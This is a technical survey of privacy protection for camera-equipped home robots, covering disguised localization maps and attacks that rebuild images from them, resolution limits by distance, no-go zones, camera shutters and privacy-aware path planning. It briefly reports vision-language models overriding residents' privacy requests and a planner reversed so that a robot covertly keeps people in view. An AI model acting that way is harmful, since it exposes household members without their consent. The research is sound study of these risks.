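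Xu and Ayday also restrict only what leaves the robot. They assume that the robot's perception software is trustworthy and say that their method offers no protection if someone compromises that software. The method cannot take back data that has already left the robot.

Hiding sensitive content after capture works best against leaks that begin after upload, such as those involving iRobot's contractors and DJI's servers. In the iRobot case, protecting the woman photographed on the toilet would have required obscuring her whole body, not just her face. The method works least well against someone with full control of the robot, as in the Shark case.

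Accepting that risk lets the robot navigate with a sharp picture, including the fine texture and thin cables that a 16×16 image would lose. A maker could reduce the risk by redacting pictures on a separate chip, next to the sensor, that the main computer could not reprogram. An intruder in the main computer would then find only redacted pictures, but the navigation software would have to use them too.

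## Localizing a robot without exposing its map

A robot that deletes every picture it takes may still keep data that someone could use to rebuild them. Robots that localize visually store a map of small visual details, and some send that map, or details of what they currently see, to a server. Redaction before mapping removes only what a detector finds, and cameras that scramble light before recording it are still at an early stage. Some researchers have therefore tried to disguise the map itself.

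### What a feature map stores

Software builds a feature map by finding the same distinctive patches in many overlapping pictures and working out where the lines of sight to each patch meet. The map stores that position as a three-dimensional point, together with the patch's descriptor. SIFT, a widely used hand-designed method, describes each patch with 128 numbers, while SuperPoint, a neural network, uses 256. A map often has several hundred thousand points. At two bytes per number, 200,000 SuperPoint descriptors take up about 100 megabytes.

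To find its pose, the robot extracts patches from its current frame and searches the map for similar descriptors. Each match links a pixel to a point in the room. Some matches are wrong, because one chair leg looks much like another, so the software usually runs RANSAC, a procedure that picks a few matches at random, calculates a pose from them and counts how many other matches agree. It repeats this many times and keeps the pose that the most matches agree with.

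Panek and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that lacks the computing power for reliable visual localization, so it sends its current view to a server, which holds a model of the home and returns the robot's pose. Using a server can also save battery power. In other cases, the robot and the map belong to different people. *Snail* (Choncholas, Kachana and colleagues, 2024) describes a delivery robot in a private building. The building's owner does not want to give the robot the full map, and the robot should not share pictures of the people it passes.

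### Rebuilding pictures from points

Mapping software typically discards the original pictures, but an inversion attack can produce new ones from the map. The attacker chooses a viewpoint, calculates where each map point would appear from there, and places the point's descriptor at that pixel. A neural network then turns this mostly empty image into a complete picture. The network is trained on ordinary photographs paired with their descriptors, so the attacker does not need any pictures of the home.

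Shibuya, Sumikura and Sakurada (2020), in *Privacy Preserving Visual SLAM*, credit Pittaluga and colleagues with showing that a sparse set of points and their attributes is enough to restore detailed images from arbitrary viewpoints. These can include viewpoints from which the robot never took a picture.

Chelani, Benbihi and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscation Based Privacy Preserving Representations are Recoverable Using Neighborhood Information*, compared such pictures with real photographs of small indoor scenes. Pictures rebuilt from map points had an average SSIM (a similarity score where 1 means identical) of 0.58, while those rebuilt from the features of a single image averaged 0.74. A robot that uploads only the features of its current frame can therefore expose that frame too.

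The attack needs each point's position as well as its descriptor. Without positions, the network cannot place each detail correctly in the picture. Several defences therefore leave the descriptors intact and hide the positions.

### Turning each point into a line

*Privacy Preserving Image-Based Localization* (Speciale, Schönberger and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first such defence. The software replaces every map point with a line that passes through it in a random direction. In the resulting line cloud, each descriptor belongs to a line instead of a point. Yang and colleagues later combined this method with redaction.

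If the point is **X** and the random direction is **d**, the software stores **d** and the cross product

**w** = **X** × **d**

Suppose **X** is (1, 0.5, 3) in metres and **d** is (1, 0, 0). Then **w** is (0, 3, −0.5). The point (4, 0.5, 3), which is 3 metres further along the line, gives the same **w**, so you cannot tell from the stored numbers which of the two points was the original.

The robot can still use the line to find its pose, but each match gives it less information. A pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. Matching a pixel to a known point gives two equations, one for the pixel's horizontal position and one for its vertical position, so three matches provide the six equations needed.

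A line in the room appears as a line in the image, and the robot knows only that the matched pixel lies somewhere on it. If the pixel is at (*u*, *v*), this gives a single equation,

l₁·u + l₂·v + l₃ = 0

where the three coefficients depend on the map line and the unknown pose. In the example, a camera at the origin that looks along the third axis with a focal length of 500 pixels would see the original point 167 pixels to one side of the image centre and 83 pixels above or below it. The line runs horizontally across the image at the height of 83 pixels. A match therefore confirms the height but not the sideways position, and the robot needs six matches to get six equations.

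Needing six matches instead of three makes RANSAC slower, because every match in a random selection has to be right. If 64 per cent of matches are correct, about one in four selections of three matches contains no errors, compared with about one in fifteen selections of six. In the researchers' tests, the software needed 31 attempts on average with points and 158 with lines.

Extra sensors reduce the number of matches the robot needs. A depth camera measures where a matched patch is in three dimensions. Requiring that position to lie on a map line gives two equations per match, so three matches are enough again. An accelerometer measures which way is down, which removes two of the three unknowns in orientation. With an ordinary image, the robot then needs four matches instead of six.

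Speciale and colleagues tested the method on 15 indoor and outdoor scenes recorded with phones and a HoloLens headset. The poses it estimated were nearly as accurate as those from ordinary maps, and it remained reliable when they kept only one point in 20.

They also identified several limits. A successful match reveals the original point, because the line of sight from the camera crosses the map line there. Whoever receives the robot's pixels and its pose can therefore recover the objects in view, though not the rest of the map. The software must also create the lines only once, because an attacker with two versions of the map, each with different random lines, can find each point where its two lines cross. This could be a problem for a home robot that regularly rebuilds its map, since the attacker could use the descriptors to pair up old and new lines.

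Finally, the lines bunch together where there are many points, which might reveal the shape of the scene. Speciale and colleagues expected the sparse maps used in practice to be fairly resistant to an attack based on this, but called for a more thorough analysis.

### Line clouds in real time

A moving robot must update its pose many times a second. Shibuya and colleagues found that calculating a pose from six line matches took 140 milliseconds per frame. Their SLAM system took 31 milliseconds on an eight-core desktop computer, fast enough for about 32 frames per second.

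The system first builds a small point map from the robot's own video, then fits it to the server's line cloud. Because the two maps may differ in scale, the fit has seven unknowns instead of six, and four matches between points and lines provide eight equations. After that, the system predicts each new pose from the robot's recent movement. It divides each line into points and searches for matches only near where those points should appear, instead of along the whole line.

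As the robot moves, a process called bundle adjustment repeatedly corrects the estimated camera poses and map points to reduce the remaining errors. This normally requires a record of the pixel at which each map point appeared in earlier pictures. A line cloud cannot include that record, because the old pixel and camera pose would reveal the point. The researchers instead use the initial position of each line in the earlier picture.

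Using the sequence of images made the system more accurate as well as faster. On one simulated route, its average position error was 0.20 metres, compared with 0.78 metres when the software calculated each pose separately from six matches.

Hiding the points made position estimates moderately less accurate. In simulated streets with an ordinary lens, the average error was 3.65 metres with a line cloud and 3.29 metres with a point map. On KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car, it was 4.49 metres with lines and 3.80 metres with points. With simulated panoramic images, the errors were practically the same. The researchers did not measure position errors indoors. Errors of several metres would be too large in a flat, but these routes were much longer than a flat.

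The researchers tested privacy using a desk scene. After making the line cloud, they removed two personal objects and changed what the computer screens showed, then ran the system on a second video. The system did not restore the missing objects, because no pixel in the new video matched their lines. This test shows what the system reveals during normal use, but an attacker would analyse the line cloud directly.

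### Finding the points again

Kunal Chelani, Fredrik Kahl and Torsten Sattler published such an attack in 2021, and Chelani and colleagues summarized it in the 2024 study. Each line passes through its original point, so the shortest distance between two lines can't exceed the distance between their points. If two points on a bookshelf were 5 centimetres apart, their lines must pass within 5 centimetres of each other. Lines through points on opposite sides of a room usually pass much farther apart.

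The attacker uses these gaps to guess which points were neighbours, then moves each point along its line to the position that best fits its neighbours. This recovers approximate positions from the line cloud alone. The line cloud also contains the descriptors, so the attacker can then run an ordinary inversion attack.

Other researchers responded with methods that made the gaps less informative. One method draws each line through two map points. Another, called a ray cloud, draws every line through one of two shared centres. A third replaces points with planes and divides them among three servers. A fourth swaps one coordinate between random pairs of points, so a point on a lamp might be given the height of a point on a skirting board.

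The 2024 attack works on all of them if the attacker knows which points were neighbours. For each hidden point, let *O* be the set of places where it could be, such as a line or a plane, and let O₁, O₂ and so on be the corresponding sets for its neighbours. The attacker chooses the position *x* in *O* that minimizes

d(x, O₁) + d(x, O₂) + … + d(x, Oₖ)

where *d* is the shortest distance from *x* to each set. For a line, this means sliding the point along until it is as close as possible to all its neighbours' lines. To cope with wrong neighbours, the software tries small groups of them and discards those that do not fit.

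The table shows the percentage of points in small indoor scenes that the attack placed within 10 centimetres of their true positions. For these tests, the researchers took the neighbours from the original map and replaced some with wrong ones.

| Disguise | All neighbours right | Half wrong | Four-fifths wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines through two points | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| Ray cloud | 94.6 | 91.9 | 78.7 |
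| Planes | 93.4 | 82.8 | 20.9 |
| Swapped coordinates | 88.2 | 67.7 | 31.1 |

The disguises protect very little once an attacker knows the correct neighbours. Pictures rebuilt from the points recovered this way had SSIM scores of 0.55 to 0.57, almost as high as the 0.58 from the undisguised map.

A real attacker does not have the original map, but might infer the neighbours from the descriptors. A descriptor of a keyboard key, for example, probably belongs near descriptors of other keys. The researchers trained a neural network to recognize such relationships using 309,000 images from 184 other indoor scenes. The network was right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time with SuperPoint descriptors and about 35 per cent with SIFT.

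The complete attack was tested only on single images, in which a random line through each feature point hid its position. In images 640 pixels wide, the attack placed 86 per cent of SuperPoint features and 68 per cent of SIFT features within 25 pixels of their true positions. The rebuilt pictures were imperfect, but objects were recognizable.

The network could handle only a few thousand descriptors, too few for a typical map, though a larger network or more memory could extend the attack to whole maps. The case against the original line cloud is strong because its geometry reveals the neighbours. The other map disguises can be broken in principle, but the researchers did not break one using only what a stolen map contains. Someone would also have to get into all three servers to attack the version with planes.

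Changing the descriptors as well as the positions might make neighbours harder to identify. LDP-Feat is a recent method that disguises descriptors, and Panek and colleagues know of no attack that overcomes it. Choncholas and colleagues object that its privacy guarantee weakens with every image a robot sends. A robot that stands still and keeps localizing could soon exceed a reasonable limit on privacy loss.

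### Learning a room's contents from poses

A server has to return poses even if it never leaks its map. *Privacy-Preserving Representations are not Enough* (Chelani, Sattler and colleagues, 2023) shows that those poses can reveal what is in a room. The attacker needs pictures of objects similar to those that might be there and permission to query the server, but no access to the map or to anyone else's images.

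Localization software has to tolerate changes in lighting and small changes in the furniture. As a result, it may also return a pose for a picture of a similar sofa in a different building. One such pose proves little, so the attacker sends many pictures of the sofa from different angles. They have already built a three-dimensional model of the sofa and know where each picture was taken relative to it. If the poses the server returns are arranged in roughly the same way around a spot in the room, there is probably a similar sofa there.

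The researchers tested this in seven furnished display rooms at an IKEA shop. They photographed 38 objects separately in the stock area, taking 100 to 200 pictures of each. The objects were the same models as in the display rooms, but often differed in colour or size. In most rooms, the attack achieved a precision of about 0.4, compared with 0.19 for guessing, and a recall of about 0.6. In a room with five of the objects, it would find about three and correctly rule out 29 of the 33 absent ones.

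The attack also placed generic office objects, such as a whiteboard and a desk, in a scanned office that contained different models. The researchers judged the placements by eye and adjusted some settings for each object, so the attack was not fully automatic. They also assumed the attacker knew the map's scale.

The server could refuse pictures that show only one object, but attack pictures often include part of something else, and a robot close to a bookcase may legitimately see nothing but books. The server would also need information about which objects were in the room, and an intruder could steal that information. Making the localization software less tolerant of error weakens the attack. With SIFT, for example, the attack found none of the objects in one of the rooms at two of the three error tolerances that the researchers tried. But the same change could prevent the robot from working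 out where it is after someone moves a chair.

For a single home, the server could answer only the household's own robot. That would stop outsiders as long as the access check worked, but the servers behind the DJI Romo failed to make this distinction. Limiting the number of queries might not help much, because testing all 38 objects would take 3,800 to 7,600 pictures, and a robot that localizes once a second sends 3,600 in an hour. A shared map of a hospital or shopping centre is more exposed because it has to serve many users.

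### Storing labels instead of descriptors

SegLoc, a method from 2023, replaces each descriptor with a segmentation label. According to Panek and colleagues, it represents the robot's view as a picture of labels, starts from a rough pose, and adjusts that pose until the labels of the map points line up with those in the picture.

A descriptor of a painting can contain enough texture for an inversion network to reconstruct part of it. Many different patches share the same label, so a label alone does not determine which painting it was. But SegLoc leaves the points in their true positions, so anyone who obtains the map can see the layout of the room and perhaps recognize some furniture from its shape. SegLoc also needs a segmentation network trained for each scene, which would mean training one for every home.

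### Matching outlines

In April 2026, Panek and colleagues proposed a simpler method that does not store a point map. The server stores reference pictures only as outlines, each with its camera pose. The outlines are made with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which divides an image into regions without naming them. The robot converts its current view in the same way. The server selects the 20 most relevant reference pictures, a matching network called RoMa finds corresponding places in the outlines, and standard software calculates the pose of the robot's camera.

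They also tried filling each region with a random colour, but this worked less well because the same cushion might be green in one picture and purple in the next. A third version kept the original photographs and blacked out people, screens, books, paintings and other listed objects.

The table compares these methods on Indoor-6, a collection of six multi-room scenes, five of them flats. It gives the average percentage of images whose estimated pose was within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees of the true pose. The learned-landmark method trains a neural network to find particular places in one building, so it does not store descriptors.

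| Method | Within 5 cm and 5° |
|---|---|
| Original images, no protection | 85.8% |
| Listed objects blacked out | 84.6% |
| SAM outlines | 71.8% |
| Learned landmarks | 46.9% |
| SegLoc | 43.4% |

The first three rows use the same way of calculating the pose. A second way raised the scores to 79.6 per cent for outlines and 92.7 per cent for blacked-out objects. Outlines therefore scored much higher than the protected alternatives, but 14 percentage points lower than unprotected images. The loss was larger in four single-room scenes, where the average score fell from 94 per cent to 68 per cent.

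Some of the lead over the older methods comes from RoMa, the matching program. On daytime outdoor pictures of Aachen, the share of outline images located within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees fell from 72 to 25 per cent when the researchers used a lighter matching program, XFeat, instead. They also took the older methods' scores from the original papers.

On Aachen, under the same limits, the leading unprotected system Hloc located 88 per cent of daytime images and 72 per cent of night-time images, while the best results for outlines were 74 and 60 per cent. In outdoor scenes in Cambridge, the typical position error was 12 centimetres with swapped coordinates and about 22 with outlines. However, the 2024 attack can undo coordinate swapping.

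Besides outlines, the main method uses a list of 2,048 numbers, calculated from each *original* image, to select the 20 reference pictures. The robot has to send this list with its outlines, and the server has to store one for every reference picture. Panek and colleagues consider the lists safe because each one summarizes a whole image, and they think it unlikely that anyone could recover more than the type of scene, but they did not test this with an attack. Speciale and colleagues had warned in 2019 that inversion could also threaten localization methods based on image retrieval.

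When the researchers calculated the lists from outlines instead, accuracy fell sharply. In Aachen, the share of images localized to within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees fell from 72 to 52 per cent by day and from 54 to 34 per cent at night. A retrieval network trained on outlines might do better, since theirs was trained on ordinary photographs.

The reference poses also came from the original images, but this is less of a problem because a robot could calculate them at home before uploading anything. If the server has to calculate the poses from outlines, the average score on Indoor-6 is about 52 per cent, although that test also used a different matching program.

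The researchers did not measure privacy, arguing that people want to hide different things. An outline can show that a painting is on the wall without showing which one, but large text can remain legible because the letters keep their shapes. They therefore tested a version that skips areas where a text detector finds writing, and accuracy hardly changed. Outlines also preserve the shape of a person's body. Someone with access to the server could combine many views to recover more of that shape or to build a three-dimensional model of the room.

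The robot has to make the outlines itself, because sending the original picture to the server would expose it. Making them took 2.8 seconds per image on a powerful data-centre graphics processor, compared with 0.26 seconds for blacking out objects. A robot that relies on a server because its own processor is weak could not keep up. Coarser outlines took 1.1 seconds but were less accurate in most tests, and smaller versions of SAM might reduce the time further.

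### Calculating a pose from encrypted data

Snail uses cryptography to let two servers calculate the robot's pose together without learning the image features, the map or the pose itself. They use a garbled circuit, in which the first server writes the calculation as a network of simple logic gates and replaces every possible 0 and 1 with a random-looking key. The second server uses the keys entering each gate to decrypt the key that comes out. It can complete the calculation without knowing which keys mean 0 and which mean 1, and only the robot can decode the result.

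The pose calculation itself is standard. Software starts with a guess, works out where the matched map points Mᵢ would appear in the image, and compares those positions with the pixels Iᵢ where the robot saw them. It then changes the pose to reduce

Σ ‖proj(pose, Mᵢ) − Iᵢ‖²

and repeats until the error is small enough. The number of repetitions can reveal information even if everything else is encrypted. If one room is easier to localize in than the others, for example, the servers could tell from the shorter calculations when the robot was there.

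The simple solution is to always run the maximum number of steps, which is 20 in a common software library. Choncholas and colleagues instead have the servers perform one step per request. All steps look identical to the servers, so they cannot distinguish a request that refines the current pose from one that starts on a new image. The security argument holds once the servers have performed at least 20 steps. This method was more than 100 times faster than the simple solution.

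The method is still slow. Finding a pose from six matched points took 11 seconds, and the researchers estimate that 256 points would take about 160 seconds and require the servers to exchange 64 gigabytes. The same calculation without encryption takes tens of milliseconds. A robot vacuum cleaner travelling at 0.3 metres per second would move more than 3 metres during the 11-second calculation.

The researchers demonstrated the system on Turbo, a small robot they built around a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They allowed it to move 10 centimetres between localizations, or about a centimetre per second. It went somewhat faster in practice, because after the first pose a single step was often enough. Turbo navigated using printed markers with known positions, which provide a few very reliable matches. A robot in an ordinary living room would have to match furniture instead, and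 would probably need more matches.

Unlike the geometric disguises, Snail has a mathematical proof of security, but the proof assumes that both servers follow the protocol and do not combine their information. The first server can interpret the keys and the second has access to the keys the robot sent, so together they could read the robot's data. If the robot's maker ran both servers, the encryption would not protect the household from the maker.

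When someone else owns the map, the robot also needs a private way to determine which map points match its image. The researchers left this for future work. A dishonest robot operator could also try the pose attack here, because the robot still receives the poses.

### Keeping the map on the robot

A robot that localizes entirely on board needs none of these exchanges. It sends no images, features or poses to a server, and outsiders have no service to query. Panek and colleagues acknowledge that visual localization is feasible on devices with limited resources, and a 100-megabyte map is small by current standards.

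The case for using a server is weak in a single home, especially when protecting the data requires extra work. A robot that could produce detailed outlines quickly would probably have enough computing power to localize without help. In Snail's power test, the Raspberry Pi drew 3.7 watts while calculating unencrypted poses every 20 milliseconds. Leaving the calculation to servers reduced the draw to 2.8 watts, but the servers returned dummy answers to maintain that rate. The 0.9-watt saving is small for a robot whose motors may use tens of watts. The comparison excludes finding and matching features in a large map, which might still be too much work for the cheapest robots.

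Keeping the map on a server makes more sense when many robots share it or when its owner does not trust the robot. If a hospital gave every delivery robot a full copy of its map, a thief could get the whole map by stealing one robot. With a server, encrypted computation could protect both the map and the robot's data, if it became fast enough.

Localizing on board does not protect the stored map. An intruder with the kind of access that the Shark flaw allowed could copy the map's points and descriptors and rebuild pictures of the home from them. A thief or a second-hand buyer might be able to do the same. Encrypting the robot's storage would help if someone removed the memory chip, but not if an intruder had access to the running robot, because the robot has to decrypt the map to use it.

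The robot could also store fewer map points. Speciale and colleagues' line clouds still worked with a twentieth of the points, and Chelani and colleagues note in their 2024 study that sparser maps make inversion less effective but localization somewhat less accurate. The robot could instead store the map in a neural network that predicts the room coordinates of each pixel. Choncholas and colleagues cite evidence that images can be recovered from such networks too, although some researchers call them inherently private because they contain no points to invert. One such network, DSAC*, localized only 30 per cent of Indoor-6 images to within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees.

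Even a map without descriptors would show the layout of the rooms, and Xu and Ayday found that this can be enough to identify a home.

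## Adjusting image detail to distance and user choice

A fixed resolution of 16×16 pixels may hide more than necessary when everyone is across the room, and too little when the robot stops beside someone's face. Huang and colleagues therefore studied how much detail people accept at different distances. Their findings suggest adjusting the level of detail as the robot moves. Owners can also limit where the robot goes and which way its camera points.

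### How preferences change as the robot approaches

In their second study, Huang and colleagues used three pictures from each of the GreetingBot Mini's ten drives towards private items, taken at more than 3 metres, 0.9 to 1.2 metres, and 30 to 45 centimetres. They showed 149 people each picture at 384×384, 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 pixels, side by side. Participants chose the highest resolution at which they thought the picture contained no private information, and the highest at which they thought any private information was unrecognizable.

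From more than 3 metres, the most common answer to both questions was 32×32. For "contains no private information", the most common answer dropped to 16×16 at middle range, and most people chose 16×16 or 8×8 at close range. For "not recognizable", it stayed at 32×32 at middle range and dropped to 16×16 at close range.

The researchers measured these shifts with a statistical model that accounts for differences in how strict people are and how revealing the pictures are. The model gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of someone choosing a lower resolution at another distance with the odds at far range. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The table shows what each odds ratio would mean if 30 per cent of people insisted on 16×16 or less at far range.

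| Question | Distance | Odds ratio | Share insisting on 16×16 or less, if 30% do at far range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no private information | Middle | 3.64 | 61% |
| Contains no private information | Near | 7.59 | 76% |
| Not recognizable | Middle | 1.08 | 32% |
| Not recognizable | Near | 10.08 | 81% |

The ratio of 1.08 is so close to 1 that chance could easily explain it. The ratio of 10.08 is the largest, but it measures a change rather than how strict people ended up. At close range, 8×8 was a more popular answer to the question about containing private information.

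The resolutions offered may have made people look stricter at far range than they were. Someone who would have accepted 96×96 had to choose 32×32, because the next option up was 384×384. The analysis also left out "N/A" answers, some of which may have come from people who found even 8×8 too revealing.

The vision-language model's answers followed the same trend. For 32×32 images, P-non fell from 0.50 at far range to 0.20 at middle range and 0.10 at close range. When the prompt asked about recognizable information, P-non fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and then 0.40. There were only ten pictures at each distance, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact values.

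### A rule for choosing the resolution

Huang and colleagues propose a distance-to-resolution policy, which lowers the resolution as the robot gets closer and lets the user decide how strict to be. They don't give fixed settings, so the table uses the most common answers from the study. The stricter user wants no private information in the image, while the more lenient user only wants that information to be unrecognizable.

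| Distance to the private item | Stricter user | More lenient user |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 m | 32×32 | 32×32 |
| 0.9 to 1.2 m | 16×16 | 32×32 |
| 30 to 45 cm | 16×16 or 8×8 | 16×16 |

The study did not cover the distances in between. A cautious robot would switch early, at 3 metres and again at 90 centimetres for the stricter user, and only at 90 centimetres for the lenient one.

Lowering the resolution in these steps slows the increase in detail as the robot approaches but does not stop it. With a 60-degree lens and a 32-pixel-wide image, a face 16 centimetres wide covers about 1.5 pixels at 3 metres and about 11 at 40 centimetres. Switching to 16×16 reduces the 11 pixels to 5.5, still almost four times as wide as at 3 metres. McPherson and colleagues' attack still worked well on faces of about that size. At 8×8, the face would be less than three pixels wide.

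To keep a face of width *w* at no more than *p* pixels, the image width *N* would have to shrink in proportion to the distance *d*:

N = p·2·d·tan(θ/2) / w

With a limit of 1.5 pixels, the image could be 32 pixels wide at 3 metres, but only 11 at 1 metre and 4 at 40 centimetres. A 4×4 image would give a robot very little information to steer by, and the study did not test anything smaller than 8×8.

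### Knowing when to switch

Unlike the researchers, a robot in a home would not know where the private items were. At 3 metres, a face covers only one or two pixels of a 32×32 image, so the robot may be unable to recognize it and measure its distance. Taking a sharp picture to look for faces would again put a readable image in the robot's memory.

A depth sensor could help because it measures distance without recognizing anything. The robot could treat the nearest surface as private and set the image resolution by its distance. However, the robot would then use the lowest resolution much of the time, since a wall or table leg is nearly always nearby. It could instead set the resolution separately for each part of the image, making nearby surfaces coarse and leaving the far end of the room at 32×32.

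Another option is to let an AI model judge what is private. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, tested 12 vision-language models in simulated rooms. They placed sensitive items, such as medical records, among up to 20 objects and asked the models to list the sensitive ones. From ordinary viewpoints, the models did worse as clutter increased. With closer views, most found about 80 per cent of the sensitive items, although several also flagged a larger number of harmless objects. But if a robot needs a close-up to recognize a medical record, it has to take the picture that the distance rule should prevent.

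The models also struggled to judge what was appropriate. No model chose the action people had rated most appropriate in more than 65 per cent of cases. In one scenario, nine out of ten models chose to speak to a resident while delivering water, even when the resident was on a call. In another test, the models saw someone hide an object and heard that it should stay private, then received a general order that conflicted with that request. The best model chose exactly the right actions in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. The study dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

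### Who controls the setting

An intruder who controls the robot can switch its camera to any higher resolution the camera supports. A sensor with only 32×32 pixels would be safer, because nobody could use it to record images above that resolution. It could still provide every setting in the table, since software can average its pixels to make 16×16 or 8×8 images.

Residents may also disagree about the setting. The robot could use the strictest one chosen by anyone in the room, but it would have to know who was there, which is harder to tell from a coarse image. If people's phones sent their preferences to the robot, as Reinhardt and Misra suggest, the robot would not need to recognize faces, but a young child may not have a phone. One person interviewed by Bell and colleagues wanted the robot to ask permission before using any images of their child. A household could also agree on a strict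 setting for each shared room and require everyone's consent to relax it.

The navigation software in the Bonn study accepts images of different sizes, but the researchers did not report success rates when the policy changes the resolution along the way. A change from 32×32 to 16×16 might cause the software to lose a target it had just found, a common failure in the weaker systems in the earlier trials. The loss of detail may matter less near a large target. A chair that fills 40 per cent of the view covers about 100 of the 256 pixels in a 16×16 image.

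### Keeping the robot out of a room

An owner can avoid some of these problems by keeping the robot out of private rooms. Amazon explains in its privacy guide for the Astro home robot that owners can draw out-of-bounds zones in the app, but only over areas the robot has already explored. To stop it from exploring a bedroom, they have to close the door during setup. The robot sends its map to Amazon's cloud, although the company says the map contains no images or video.

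Some owners can keep their robot offline instead. Wilmot (2026), in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*, reports that DJI has added a local data mode to the Romo 2, which can keep working without a connection. While the vacuum is offline, a stranger cannot reach its camera through DJI's servers.

1X lets owners of its Neo robot set areas that are off-limits during remote control and the hours when operators may take over. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company's chief executive acknowledged that a security breach is always a risk. An intruder with full control of the robot could ignore the off-limits areas.

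No-go zones can also be temporary. *This Far, No Further* (2017) describes how a resident can use a laser pointer to show a robot a border, for example to keep it out of a bathroom.

A border on the floor does not stop the camera from seeing past it. From 1 metre outside an open doorway 90 centimetres wide, a camera with a 60-degree lens can see a strip 3.6 metres wide on a wall 3 metres inside the room. To keep the room out of view, the robot would also have to avoid the doorway or turn its camera away as it passed.

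If the only route to the kitchen passes the bedroom, banning every place with a view into the bedroom would stop the robot from reaching the kitchen. *Advanced Algorithms for Autonomous Guidance of Solar-powered UAVs* (2024) describes software for a similar problem with drones. The software bans flight only in the areas with the highest privacy risk and looks for the least risky path through the rest.

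### Covering the camera or turning it away

One of Bell and colleagues' interviewees wanted "a kill switch" that would stop all recording. Astro has a button that cuts power to its microphones, cameras, and navigation and depth sensors, but Amazon notes that the robot then cannot move.

Astro also gives people nearby some control over remote viewing. When someone starts a live view from the app, the robot displays a notice, and anyone in the room has a short time to cancel. They cannot cancel when the robot is in Away mode or investigating something it has detected, such as an unfamiliar person, so a cleaner who arrives while the owner is out could not stop the video before it starts.

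A cover can block the camera while leaving other sensors on. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026) describes a laptop webcam cover that switches between clear and opaque. The user must press a button to make it clear, but does not have to remember to cover the camera again. In an experiment with 20 people who already used webcam covers, participants trusted this one more, partly for that reason. A robot vacuum could use a similar cover that turns opaque whenever the robot returns to its charger.

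An intruder could open a motorized shutter, but people in the room could see that it was open. *PrivacEye* (2018) describes a shutter for a head-mounted camera that works like an eyelid, so that bystanders can understand it without an explanation. A shutter does not help people who cannot see it. A participant in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* wanted to know what a robot was looking at and why.

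*Ask Before It Tells* (2026) describes a bedside robot that turns its head to the wall and retracts its lens when someone shows it their palm. It starts looking again after a set time, which may be too soon for a person still getting dressed. The researchers did not use this behaviour in their trials or test whether people understood it.

A study of 56 people, *Effects of Social Behaviors of Robots in Privacy-Sensitive Situations*, tested how a robot could make people more comfortable while they changed clothes or wrote down personal information. Turning its back worked best, though concern tended to fall further when the robot combined several actions, such as announcing that it had stopped recording, moving away and turning around.

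These results show how people felt, not what the robot could record. A robot with a camera in the back of its head could make people feel safer by turning around while still filming them. *Averting Robot Eyes*, a legal essay on home robots, includes "honest anthropomorphism" among its five principles for privacy design. Under that principle, a robot that appears to look away should not have another camera pointing at the person.

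### Planning where to drive and look

Robots often move to get a better view. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a survey of such methods, warns that turning or zooming a camera can collect private details unrelated to the task. Planning software can instead choose movements that keep private things out of view.

*PANav* (Yu, Kasaei and Cao, 2024) plans routes for an office robot carrying items such as a classified file. The software finds possible routes through the hallways, draws them on a map and asks GPT-4 Turbo five times to choose the most private one, then uses the most frequent answer. In scans of three buildings, the chosen routes were 47 to 62 per cent longer than the shortest ones.

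How much privacy the detours gained is less clear. The results table shows Yu and colleagues' risk score falling by 35 to 53 per cent, but the text gives a smaller reduction for one building. The researchers say high scores indicate crowded areas, yet the printed formula gives its highest values farthest from offices and meeting rooms. The score ignores where the camera points, and a longer route gives the camera more time to record. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a real robot in one office.

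Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023), in *Robots as AI Double Agents*, took the camera's view into account. Their planner looks for the movement with the lowest cost:

cost = w·(length with a private area in view) + (1/w)·(length without one in view)

The length includes movements of the robot's joints, so the planner can turn the camera away as well as change the route. If *w* is 5, each metre with a private area in view counts as 5 and each metre without one counts as 0.2, so the planner would use up to 25 metres of unexposed movement to avoid 1 metre of exposure.

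The researchers simulated a Fetch, a research robot with an arm and a movable head. In one test, it drove among nine people with a camera on its head. In two others, it moved its arm, with a camera on the wrist, in front of one person and three people respectively. Ordinary planning kept someone in view for about a quarter of the movement in the three-person test. When the planner included the privacy cost, someone was in view for less than 0.25 per cent of the movement on average in every test, and the paths remained relatively short.

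These results depend on favourable assumptions. The people stood still, and the planner knew exactly where they were, although a real robot might have to look at them to locate them. The simulated camera also had a range of only 2 metres. A real camera with the same 42-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide would put about 160 pixels across a face 2.5 metres away, twice what Axis' guide recommends for verifying the identity of someone the viewer knows.

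The same method can make a robot spy on people. When Shome and colleagues rewarded views of people instead of penalising them, the robot kept someone in view for more than 58 per cent of its movement on average, even at the mildest setting. It still reached its destination, and its paths were less than 1.4 times as long as normal, so a household might not notice the change.

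## Avoiding collisions with restricted vision

A robot that turns its camera away from a person still has to avoid running into them. Most mobile robots can do this without a colour image because they use other sensors to tell when to stop. Lidar and depth sensors measure the distance to whatever is ahead. A bumper registers contact, and infrared cliff sensors pointed at the floor detect the top of a staircase.

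The camera lets a robot identify objects. A robot vacuum can use it to distinguish a cable from a gap between floorboards, pet waste from a toy, and a person, who may move, from a coat stand.

In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) tested two cleaning robots that avoid collisions in different ways. The Angsa, which collects litter in parks, has a colour and depth camera and a bumper, but only the bumper counts as a safety function. The researchers also tested the camera, using objects that stood in for a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole and the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot detected the objects in most instances but missed the grill leg, a chrome pipe 1.1 centimetres thick. When the camera misses something, the robot stops only after hitting it, so it has to drive slowly enough for the collision to be harmless.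 It aimed for 0.3 metres per second in autonomous mode, but its remote-control mode was faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force.

The Adlatus, a larger robot that sweeps a station underpass, has a certified laser scanner. The robot stopped before hitting a black test cylinder and at the edge of a staircase. These were pass-or-fail tests with a few objects, so they do not give a collision rate for either robot.

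The table shows what a home robot could still do without sharp colour images.

| Task | Without sharp colour images |
|---|---|
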